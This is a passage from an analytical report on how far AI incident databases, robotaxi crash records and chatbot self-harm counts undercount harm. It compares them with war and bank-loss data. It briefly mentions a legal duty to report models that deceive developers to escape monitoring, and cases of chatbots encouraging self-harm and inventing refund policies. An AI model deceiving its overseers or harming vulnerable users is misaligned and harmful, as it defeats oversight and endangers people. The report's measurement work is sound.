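Gohdes and Price (2012) raised a related problem in *First Things First* with the Battle Deaths Dataset of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which covers conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Its creators, Bethany Lacina and Nils Petter Gleditsch, had used it to argue that deaths in battle were declining. But 54% of its yearly figures aren't based on information about that year alone. For Cambodia's civil war, the dataset's creators had one best estimate of 48,800 deaths for 1980 to 1986 and divided it equally among the seven years. Such averages hide any rise or fall in deaths within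 a war.

The dataset gives best estimates along with low and high figures, which can be very far apart. For Iraq in 1991, they are 1,545 and 43,245. Battle deaths mostly fall from the 1980s onwards if we use the low figures throughout, but they rise if we use low figures before 1980 and high ones for recent years. Gohdes and Price conclude that the data can't establish whether battle deaths have gone up or down since the Second World War.

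Their example shows that the range of figures is wide enough to turn the recorded decline into a rise, but it doesn't show that a rise is likely. A rise would require the older figures to be much too high or the recent ones much too low. If the records of older wars are poorer and miss more deaths, the true decline was steeper than the recorded one.

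## AI incident databases: can a severity curve be fitted to them?

Friedman and Gillespie could fit curves to battles because most entries in their lists were single fights with a casualty count. An entry in an AI incident database can be a single injury, a near miss or a warning of harm to thousands of people, and its severity is usually a score instead of a count.

### Where the entries come from

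Most entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) begin with a volunteer who reads a news story and submits it. Mengesha and colleagues report 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. 123 named contributors sent 84% of them, so the database's contents depend heavily on what this small group reads. Human editors had sorted the submissions into 1,460 incidents. The editors accept alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harm.

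The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor with software. A news platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Duplicates account for part of the monitor's larger count. The software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after an accident can appear as a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. Only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite records.

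Duplicates can also distort the shape of a severity curve. A death may lead to a lawsuit, an inquiry and a settlement, each with its own articles, while a trivial error usually gets one article. If severe incidents have more duplicate entries than mild ones, the fitted exponent will be too low.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the repository's definition of an incident, which begins "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". Taken literally, this definition excludes slow or private harms, however many people they affect.

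According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the AIID. The tracker adds no incidents of its own, so an analyst who mistook the two for independent lists in a capture–recapture estimate would find an almost perfect overlap and conclude that hardly any incidents were missing.

### Six filters

An incident enters a database only if it passes all six filters in Mengesha and colleagues' funnel: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. If a hiring program wrongly rejects older applicants, for example, an applicant who sees only their own rejection will struggle to detect the harm, or to attribute it to the program rather than a recruiter.

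Companies can miss failures in their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure excludes failures that neither people nor monitors noticed.

The first four filters, from detection to disclosure, operate before a database can collect an incident. The AIID and the OECD monitor differ only in capture and scope, and Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw largely on the same sources. Comparing their entries could help estimate how many publicly reported incidents both missed, if the analyst allowed for the shared sources, but not how many incidents never became public.

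Severe incidents can also be filtered out. Mengesha and colleagues give terrorism-related incidents only a moderate chance of inclusion, because governments may suppress them for national security reasons. This is a problem for any correction that assumes the worst events are all recorded.

### Are the small incidents missing?

An early set of ratings suggests that the AI Incident Database (AIID) does not contain mainly serious incidents, although small events are the ones most often missing from war records. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, had two annotators classify each of about a hundred AIID incidents. The database's *CSETv0* page lists 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. "Negligible" means a minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to put right.

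The database contains many minor incidents, but we don't know whether the 46 negligible ones were most of those that had happened or a tiny fraction.

These incidents may have been recorded because they were strange or embarrassing. Mengesha and colleagues place shocking chatbot outputs that go viral among the incidents most likely to reach a database, along with fatal crashes of autonomous vehicles. A developer's fame probably also makes an incident more likely to be recorded. Google developed the system in 18 of the incidents that CSET rated, three times as many as any other company, although Google also runs many AI systems. In Gillespie's model, the chance of recording a battle depends only on its size, but in AI incident databases, a trivial mistake by a famous company may be more likely to be recorded than a ruinous one by an obscure lender.

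CSET also used a single severity score for actual harm and near misses, so "severe" covers both incidents in which people died and incidents in which they almost did. The annotators confirmed harm in only 41 cases, marked 15 as near misses and left 44 as unclear. If we added up the severity of all of them, the total would include harm that never happened. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that CSET's later framework does distinguish harms that have occurred from those that have not.

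### Why a five-point score has no exponent

If each level on a scale is r times as severe as the level below, and k times as rare, a power law has

alpha = 1 + ln(k) / ln(r)

In CSET's ratings, the counts fall from 46 negligible incidents to 6 severe ones in three steps, a factor of about 2 per step. If each level were ten times as severe as the one below, alpha would be about 1.3, and the small incidents would add little to the total harm. If each level were twice as severe, alpha would be about 2.0, and every level would contribute about the same amount of harm. CSET never specified how much worse "moderate" is than "minor", so the ratings are consistent with both values of alpha, and with many others if the steps were unequal.

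The levels don't have a common unit either. CSET's "severe" can mean a few deaths or a significant disruption of civil liberties across a region. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* deals with this by scoring each kind of harm separately. It now has 13 kinds, with psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation added to the original ten. Mylius, who built the first version of the tool, says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a given level is not meant to be equally bad across categories. A 3 for privacy therefore can't be added to a 3 for physical harm.

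Scores with published numerical limits are more useful because an analyst can treat each level as a bin in a histogram. MIT FutureTech, a research group, set such limits for a survey of experts, and the tracker's limits may be similar. For direct financial loss, the levels are under $10,000, $10,000 to $1 million, $1 million to $100 million, $100 million to $10 billion, and over $100 billion (no level covers $10 billion to $100 billion). In each of the middle three levels, the upper limit is a hundred times the lower limit. If those levels had 100, 10 and 1 incidents, from lowest to highest, the formula would give an exponent of 1.5.

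For physical harm, level 3 on the same scale covers 1 to 99 deaths and level 4 covers 100 to a million. We can find an exponent that exactly fits any two incident counts, so we can't use these two levels to test whether a power law is right. We also can't search for a cut-off within a level, because an accident with two deaths has the same level as one with ninety.

In a June 2026 export from the tracker, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents scored 1 for direct financial harm and ten scored 5. If a 5 meant more than $100 billion, as in the survey, those ten incidents would have cost over $1 trillion in total. Either the tracker's limits are lower than the survey's or some of the scores are wrong. The bottom level, "negligible", is also unsuitable for fitting a curve because it includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind being scored.

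A language model assigns the scores after reading the reports. Mylius estimated from spot-checks that around 20% of incidents might have a score one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Even rare errors can distort the top of the scale. Suppose 1,000 incidents belong at level 2 and 20 at level 4. If the model scores 2% of the level-2 incidents two points too high, level 4 will appear to contain 40 incidents.

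### Deaths, people and money

Fitting a severity curve properly requires a number for the harm in each incident. Deaths are the easiest harm to count. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article on definitions, lists financial loss and the number of people affected as quantifiable, and reputational harm as harder to quantify.

CSET's early annotation records whether anyone died, but not how many people did. It marks 8 incidents out of 100 as fatal. Only six were rated severe, although the "moderate" rating excludes deaths, so the two fields don't fully agree. At the 8% rate, 1,600 incidents would include about 130 fatal ones, more than the 50 that Clauset and colleagues suggest for a reliable exponent. The actual number may be lower because the mix of incidents has changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the most common purpose of the systems involved is now making deepfake videos. A researcher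 would also have to read the reports to find the number of deaths in each case.

An older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows how many incidents involved more than 1,000 or more than a million people, but it counts people who were "harmed or exposed to risk". A faulty program with a million users has exposed a million people but may have harmed only twelve of them. Using exposure to measure severity would make incidents involving the most widely used products appear the most severe.

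CSET also has a field for financial cost, which annotators fill in only if a source states or estimates one. Journalists are probably more likely to give a figure when the loss is large. A missing cost could mean that the loss was small, that the journalist did not ask, or that the harm was not financial. An analyst would have to model these possibilities separately.

Even with good numbers, a single curve for all AI incidents would make little sense, because there is no obvious reason why scams and car crashes should have the same exponent. But if we split the data, some groups become very small. The June 2026 export puts 567 incidents under malicious actors, 314 under system failures, 243 under discrimination and toxicity, and 196 under misinformation, but only 42 under human–computer interaction, which includes harms from relying on chatbots, and 24 under socioeconomic and environmental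 harms. These groups would shrink further once we set aside the incidents below a cut-off.

A different problem is that one AIID incident can correspond to several instances of harm, as CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* notes. One such composite record can change the whole fit. If 50 incidents follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5, adding one entry that describes a pattern 10,000 times the size of the cut-off lowers the fitted exponent to 2.2. According to the table near the start of this report, the share of harm from events below ten times the cut-off would then drop from 68% to 37%. Mengesha and colleagues handle such entries by giving each one a range of counts. In their search for harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm, two composite entries accounted for nearly all of a 2025 count of between 10,014 and 110,025.

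Removing composite records gives a cleaner curve, as it did for the conflict data from Angola, but it may also remove most of the harm from the data. Splitting them into separate cases keeps the harm but requires details that the sources rarely give. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether to count one incident or many when the same failure recurs or one model harms many people.

### Concentration scores and insurers' tails

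In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) used the severity scores without converting them into quantities. They analysed the 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 export, with scores for ten kinds of harm. The tracker gives each kind three scores per incident, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For each kind, they counted how many incidents had each score from 1 to 5, then measured how unevenly the incidents were spread over the five scores, using a version of the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. Environmental harm was the most unevenly spread, at 0.461, and malicious content the least, at 0.359. They suggest that the categories with the highest values may warrant closer examination.

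Environmental harm ranks highest because the database records almost none of it. The spread is most uneven when every incident has the same score, even if that score is the lowest. If all 1,498 incidents had scored 1 for environmental harm on all three measures, the formula would have given 0.462. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident has ever scored above negligible for direct environmental damage.

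Another measure in the same paper rises as scores move towards the top of the scale. On this measure, malicious content ranks first for direct harm and environmental harm ranks last, the reverse of the other ranking. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high concentration doesn't by itself indicate greater severity or more victims. Neither measure has a unit, so we can't use either to work out the total harm or how much of it is missing.

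MIT FutureTech asked experts to judge severity instead of using incident records. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. The averages form a rough severity distribution for each risk. But they summarise beliefs about the future, so they can't be used to estimate how many past incidents a database missed.

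Insurers care about the top of the severity curve because one enormous loss can cost more than thousands of ordinary claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by insurers and AI researchers, reports "signs of thickening tails" and cites a series of cases as evidence. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, alleging that it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false claims in Google's AI search results. Wrongful death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

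The worst incident can become more severe without the tail getting heavier, simply because there are more incidents. Trout and colleagues also built an index of incidents involving frontier AI, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. With four times as many incidents, the largest would typically be about 2.5 times as severe if the exponent stayed at 2.5. The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far bigger than that, but we can't tell from a few chosen cases how much of it comes from a change in the curve. Trout and colleagues say only that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody makes much effort to control the extreme risks.

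Settlements are also an imperfect measure of harm. Trout and colleagues expect large settlements partly because the defendants are rich and the victims were young. The same death would lead to a smaller settlement if the chatbot came from a company with no money, so a curve fitted to insured losses would describe the harm to insurers better than the harm to everyone else.

Their index of AI use grew by about 350% a year, faster than their index of incidents, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over two years. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. If both trends are real, AI could be getting safer per use while the number of incidents and the size of the worst ones both grow.

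### Losses that banks would rather not announce

Banks are a closer precedent than wars because some researchers have studied bank losses through public reports. Operational losses are what a bank loses through fraud, failed systems, lawsuits and mistakes. In *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston used losses gathered from public sources to estimate how much capital large international banks need against such events. They found that this capital would often exceed the capital for market risk. By the time a later version, *Capital and Risk*, appeared in 2006, multiple operational losses had each exceeded a billion dollars.

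Guillen, Gustafsson and Nielsen, in *Combining underreported internal and external data for operational risk measurement*, distinguish two ways in which public lists of bank losses are incomplete. Losses below some threshold are never recorded, and some losses above it go unreported at random. An analyst who knows the threshold can deal with the first gap by fitting the curve only to losses above it, but the second requires a model of how likely a loss is to be reported.

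One way to build such a model is to give every loss its own hidden threshold. A small fraud may come out because an employee talks to a reporter, and a large one may stay quiet because the bank settles quickly, but larger losses are more likely to pass. Write G(x) for the chance that a loss of size x exceeds its threshold. As an illustration, let

G(x) = x / (x + $10 million)

A loss of $1 million then has a 9% chance of becoming public, a loss of $10 million a 50% chance, and a loss of $1 billion a 99% chance. The analyst can estimate G, the reporting probability from the start of this report, together with f, the true distribution of loss sizes, by choosing the pair that makes the recorded losses most probable. The data can help locate the threshold because the curve of recorded losses bends around it. If the true losses follow a power law, recorded losses well below $10 million appear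 to have an exponent about one lower than the true exponent, while those far above it show the true one.

But the fit can't detect secrecy that affects losses of every size equally, just as Friedman's curve could not show whether half of the large battles were missing. Very large bank losses plausibly do become public nearly always, since auditors and shareholders would notice a missing billion. A loan applicant refused by a faulty program, however, has no auditor and may never learn of the mistake.

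*Using External Data in Operational Risk* (Guillen et al.) uses expert estimates to correct public loss data. Experts judged how badly losses of different sizes were under-reported, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to their answers to make the correction. Editors of AI incident databases could make similar estimates for a narrow category, such as chatbot errors that cost a company money. Their estimates would be much less reliable for harms that the victims had not noticed.

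### Legal thresholds

A law requiring every developer to report every incident above a known size could make the problem easier. G would then be 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the analyst could fit f without estimating how disclosure depends on size. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets such a clear threshold.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Combines small incidents with the same cause? |
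|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; any death or injury after interference with a model's weights or loss of control; some kinds of deception by a model | No |
| EU rules for financial firms (DORA) | Measures such as 100,000 clients affected, over 24 hours of disruption or over €100,000 in losses | Yes |

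The AI Act sets a clear threshold for deaths, which is one. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that developers have no measurable test for "serious" harm to health. They also doubt that a developer could check its data for every possible breach of fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The reporting duties cover only high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, so many AI products fall outside them.

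SB 53 sets precise but very high thresholds for catastrophic harm, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. If deaths from AI incidents followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, one incident with at least 50 deaths would imply about 350 fatal incidents in total. With an exponent of 2.0, it would imply 50. If no incident that large has happened yet, the total can't be estimated this way.

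The law has other triggers with no minimum of 50. A developer must report a single injury if it results from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. The reporting threshold depends on how the harm happened, so an analyst would need a separate curve for each cause. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition.

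Both laws work badly for harm that arrives in small amounts. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays below both of California's numerical limits. EU rules require financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, so many small failures can add up to one reportable event. Gomez and colleagues included a similar step when they tested their own reporting criteria on ten cases. Five cases reached the highest category, but two of them, one about sexual deepfakes and one about psychological harm, reached it only because this step grouped many smaller harms.

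Voluntary reporting could cover events below the legal threshold for mandatory reporting. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) discuss how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can each play a part. The two kinds of report need separate labels if they are used to fit a severity curve. The probability that an event is reported would again be unknown below the threshold, and mixing the reports would hide the one event size at which that probability changes abruptly.

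Even when reporting is mandatory, someone must first detect the harm and trace it to AI. Researchers may also not see the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither California nor New York requires public disclosure, and that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

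## Self-driving cars: news reports against mandatory crash reports

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States must report their crashes to the government, which publishes the reports. We can therefore check AIID against a list that doesn't depend on the news and measure the reporting probability instead of inferring it from the shape of a curve.

The official lists are best for cars that drive themselves, such as Waymo's robotaxis and those Cruise ran until October 2023. Looser rules apply to driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

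### What companies have to report

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision that causes injury or damage, however slight. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports nationwide under a Standing General Order. A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a crash isn't exempt just because the system handed control to a human before impact.

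At first, the federal order covered almost any physical contact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the reporting threshold on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below $1,000, a crash must be reported only if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

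A $400 scratch therefore counts if a robotaxi backs into a parked car, but not if another driver backs into the robotaxi. This exclusion matters because robotaxis are mostly hit by other vehicles. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) reviewed 1,493 crashes for NHTSA and found that the self-driving car was standing still in about 60% of those where the system was engaged. Some minor injuries are also no longer counted, since a passenger's sore neck doesn't trigger a report if the passenger declines to go to hospital. Crash counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not directly comparable.

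Companies probably report nearly every crash they have to, because their cars carry sensors that register most contacts and the fines run to $27,874 a day. Ordinary drivers report much less. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a summary by the American road safety institute IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. But the case for nearly complete company reports rests on incentives, not measurement. Capture–recapture with the California and federal lists wouldn't help much, because a company that hid a crash from one agency would probably hide it from the other.

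The federal record is much weaker for driver assistance. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some carmakers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, while others receive data from the car almost immediately. The second group will report more crashes even if its cars are equally safe.

### Does the news follow the official record?

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared AIID with California's collision reports. AIID listed 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, with 565 news reports. It listed none in 57% of those months.

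The mean delay between an incident and its reports was 170 days, but the curve fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days, so most reports come quickly and a few come very late. These delays make recent months look safer than they were. The usual correction divides each recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. For example, if 60% normally arrive within a month, three reported incidents from last month count as five. This corrects for late reports but not for incidents that never make the news.

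California's record has 793 collisions. In the months both sources cover, California had up to 22 collisions a month and AIID had at most four incidents. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Shifting AIID's news-based counts by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

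Abraham and colleagues also used both series to sort months into six phases borrowed from the study of epidemics, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The two series gave the same phase in 15% of months, when chance alone would give about 10%. (They count 85 shared months, although their dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.)

That result makes the news reports look a little less reliable than they are. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurs in the California data, so all 46 are among the 72 mismatches. In the other 39 months, the two series agreed about a third of the time, which is still poor.

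The sources also count different things. The 75 AIID incidents include Teslas with a human driver, incidents outside California, and a navigation app that allegedly sent people towards wildfires, so even perfect news coverage of California's robotaxis would not have made the two series match. The low correlation shows that AIID's count is a bad guide to California collisions, but we can't use it to work out how much of the gap comes from missing news coverage.

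Cruise is a cleaner example. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company suspended its service. Its collisions in the California data dropped to nearly none, from six to eight a month. AIID's series rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the burst of press coverage. That rise could easily have been chance, but anyone using AIID alone would have missed the fall in collisions.

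They conclude that statistical models fitted to incident counts are inadequate for judging risk, and propose that panels of experts interpret the data instead. As a demonstration, they set aside the Tesla incidents and picked three turning points from AIID's reports: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. The reasoning is sensible, but they had already analysed the official series when they chose these events. A fairer test would give the news reports to experts who had not seen the official data. (The same paper applies its models to deepfakes, for which there is no official record to compare.)

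### The share of crashes that reached AIID

Abraham and colleagues tried weighting AIID's incidents by severity, but the only rating available to them concerned national security. No incident was in its top category, not even the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. We therefore need the federal reports to measure severity.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) cleaned the federal data from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and two companies sometimes report the same crash. They then removed two incidents that had no usable description and all those that were not on public roads, were not crashes or happened under human control, which left 736 crashes.

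No one has published a match between these crashes and AIID's incidents, but we can match them roughly using AIID's descriptions. AIID's *Waymo* page lists 19 incidents, three of which are collisions from this period: one with a tow truck, one with a delivery robot and one that left a cyclist with minor injuries. The Cruise crash of October 2023 is presumably among the six that seriously injured someone.

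| Worst injury in the crash | Federal crashes | Matched in AIID | Minimum share in AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 641 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Minor | 56 | 1 | 2% |
| Moderate | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Serious | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Fatal | 0 | – | – |
| Unknown, not fatal | 20 | 0 | 0% |

These figures are minimums because AIID has incidents from other companies that we haven't matched. AIID's *Cruise* page also lists a June 2022 crash that injured several people, but it doesn't give the severity of their injuries. If the worst injury was serious, the share for serious crashes rises to 33%.

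AIID has 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents from December 2020 to November 2024, and never more than four in one month, so adding December 2024 would bring the total to at most 43. Even if all 43 were among the 736 crashes in the federal data, AIID would contain 6% of them. For Waymo alone, it contains three of 488 crashes, or 0.6%.

The shares rise with severity, as in Gillespie's formula for battles, where the chance of being recorded climbs towards 100% as casualties increase. But the evidence for this rise is thin, because only one of the six serious crashes had a match, so the true chance of recording a serious crash could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The formula also needs the number of casualties, while the federal data give only the worst injury in each crash and so don't distinguish a crash in which one person broke a leg from one in which five people did.

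None of the 736 crashes was fatal, so the top of the curve is missing. Teoh and colleagues also assumed that no fatal crash had gone unreported, since one would have attracted a lot of media attention. Friedman made the same assumption about large battles, but Teoh and colleagues use expected news coverage to support the official record. The assumption is probably right for robotaxis, but we can't test it with these data.

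More recent figures don't help much with severe crashes. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) uses 1,477 crashes up to June 2025, but combines moderate, serious and fatal ones into a single class because there were so few of them.

### Which crashes should AIID contain?

Low completeness is only a fault if the missing crashes belong in the database. When someone runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, that is a crash, but the AI may have done nothing wrong. Teoh and colleagues judged that the self-driving car was the main contributor to 52 of the 736 crashes, and possibly to another 25. If only those 77 belong in AIID, the ceiling on its completeness rises from 6% to 56%. Which crashes to count matters more here than any correction for severity.

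The official crash reports also have gaps. Twelve of AIID's 19 Waymo incidents are not collisions. In one, a robotaxi reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. In others, cars drove past stopped school buses or passengers felt trapped inside. Companies aren't required to report most of these incidents, so adding up the official crashes would underestimate the total harm from self-driving cars, though probably not the injuries from collisions.

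### Cats, children and famous companies

On AIID's Waymo page, too, the amount of news coverage follows severity only loosely. Waymo's first entry in the database, a low-speed collision between a Google car and a bus in 2016, has 27 news reports. There are seven reports of a robotaxi killing a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco, two of a robotaxi striking a child near a school in Santa Monica, and one of a collision that injured a cyclist in a San Francisco bike lane.

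These numbers count the articles that reached AIID, so they depend on what its contributors read as well as what interested journalists. The child's injuries were minor, but no measure of harm to people would rank the cat's incident above the child's.

A serious crash can be missing from AIID for months. OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Injury and Fire Incidents* (2026) describes a July collision in Los Angeles that critically injured a woman. As of September 2026, AIID's Waymo page did not list the collision, though it did include a report of an empty robotaxi that caught fire in July after driving over a firework. The collision may be missing because of the delays that Abraham and colleagues found, or because the editors judged that the AI was not at fault.

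A company's fame also affects which crashes the public hears about. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* gave those crashes national coverage, though the five most recent injured nobody. Wiacek counted 434 crashes of self-driving cars and other light vehicles in the first half of 2025, and few of those can have made national news. If famous companies have mostly minor crashes, coverage of them will make minor crashes in general seem more likely to be reported than they are, and the correction for other companies' unreported minor crashes will be too small.

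### Why miles matter

Crash counts can rise because the cars became more dangerous or because they were driven more. Dividing by the miles driven separates the two. Teoh and colleagues counted Waymo's crashes in driverless operation that were severe enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. There were 16 in 2023 and 47 in 2024, nearly three times as many. But the miles driven more than quadrupled, so the rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles to 1.18.

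Over the whole period, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with injuries, the rates were 0.28 and 1.49. Part of the gap in injuries arises because Waymo's car was empty in about half of its police-reportable crashes. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but this is weaker evidence, because at the human rate we would expect only about one in its 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of none.

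Rates also offer a way to estimate total harm without a list of events:

total crashes = crashes per mile × miles driven

If Waymo's rate of injury crashes held for another 100 million miles, its cars would be in about 28 more. This estimate doesn't depend on news coverage, and unlike a severity curve, it doesn't require an assumption about how small events relate to large ones. It does assume that the rate would be the same in new places. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 1.1 per million miles in Phoenix and 3.6 in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on only two crashes.

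NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their self-driving cars drive, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, therefore overstates the case by calling self-driving cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist and saying that the miles are as easy to obtain as the crashes.

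Official mileage can also be incomplete. Abraham and colleagues divided AIID's incidents by the miles in companies' annual reports to California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles, with a slight downward trend that could be due to chance. The busiest month in that data had 1.05 million miles, so no year could have had more than 12.6 million. But Waymo reported about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. The California figures evidently leave out much of Waymo's driving, so the later rates are too high and any real decline was probably steeper. Abraham and colleagues also counted incidents from outside California.

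### How far the case carries over

Crashes almost automatically pass most of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe. The car's sensors detect the impact, the vehicle is easy to identify, and the law requires the company to record and disclose the crash. After that, a crash can be missing from AIID only because nobody submits it or the editors judge it out of scope. The shares in the table measure those two losses. For harms that victims may not notice or trace to AI, incidents are also lost at the earlier filters.

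Robotaxi crashes also have a narrow range of severity, because one crash can injure only a limited number of people, while a faulty loan-approval program can affect thousands. They are therefore a poor test of whether the reporting probability approaches 100% for the largest harms, the assumption that the war corrections depend on most. The closest thing to a large event is a fault shared by a whole fleet. In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems after 13 robotaxis reportedly entered closed construction zones on freeways. AIID lists this as a single incident, and anyone fitting a severity curve would need to decide whether to count it as one event or thirteen.

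## Chatbots and self-harm: a harm that is mostly private

Robotaxi crashes leave an official record, but when a chatbot gives a harmful reply to someone thinking about suicide, that person may be the only one who sees it. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, as NPR reported in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Nobody could have connected her death with a chatbot without reading those conversations.

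Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure this kind of harm in 2024 and 2025 by estimating the number of conversations each year in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI system encouraged them or failed to discourage them. A conversation counts even if nobody was injured. For 2025, a search of incident databases produced estimates from 4 to 110,025, while an estimate based on chatbot use was 4 million.

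### Twelve incidents or 110,025

A language model read the AIID entries, selected those that matched the question, and assigned each a minimum and maximum number of harms. By default, it received only the entry's title, its description and the parties involved. It found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025.

| What the 2025 entries describe | Entries |
|---|---|
| Individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 6 |
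| Safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies | 3 |
| Composite records | 3 |

One composite record is a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Another is a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The third is an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The last two records account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

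Neither of these entries counts harmful conversations. A user can show signs of suicidal thinking and get a good reply, and a harmful character may have had any number of conversations. So 10,014 is not a safe minimum, although Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a "hard lower bound".

The count is also nearly arbitrary. Platformer calculated from OpenAI's percentages that 1.2 million people worldwide were having conversations each week that indicated suicidal plans. If 18% of them were in the United States, a reader of the same statement could have entered 216,000 for a single week. Mengesha and colleagues checked the language model against human raters, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But the paper reports that agreement only for whether an entry matched, not for how many harms it contained.

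The cleaning described earlier reduced the OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025 to three cases, and its 8 matches for 2024 to one suicide. The researchers count four harms in the 2025 cases, presumably because one was a murder-suicide.

If we keep only individual cases, AIID's count triples from two to six and the OECD's from one to three, but chance or greater press interest could easily explain a rise in such small numbers. The researchers' procedure is to draw no conclusion about a trend when either year has fewer than three matches, and AIID had two in 2024. They nevertheless say the database counts point in the same direction as their larger estimate. That agreement is weak evidence, particularly since the larger estimate and one of the two entries that dominate AIID's count are both based on OpenAI's figures.

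### Four million, step by step

The larger estimate has the same form as multiplying crashes per mile by miles driven. Exposure is the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm, and the rate is the share of them in which the chatbot replies badly. Mengesha and colleagues built it up month by month:

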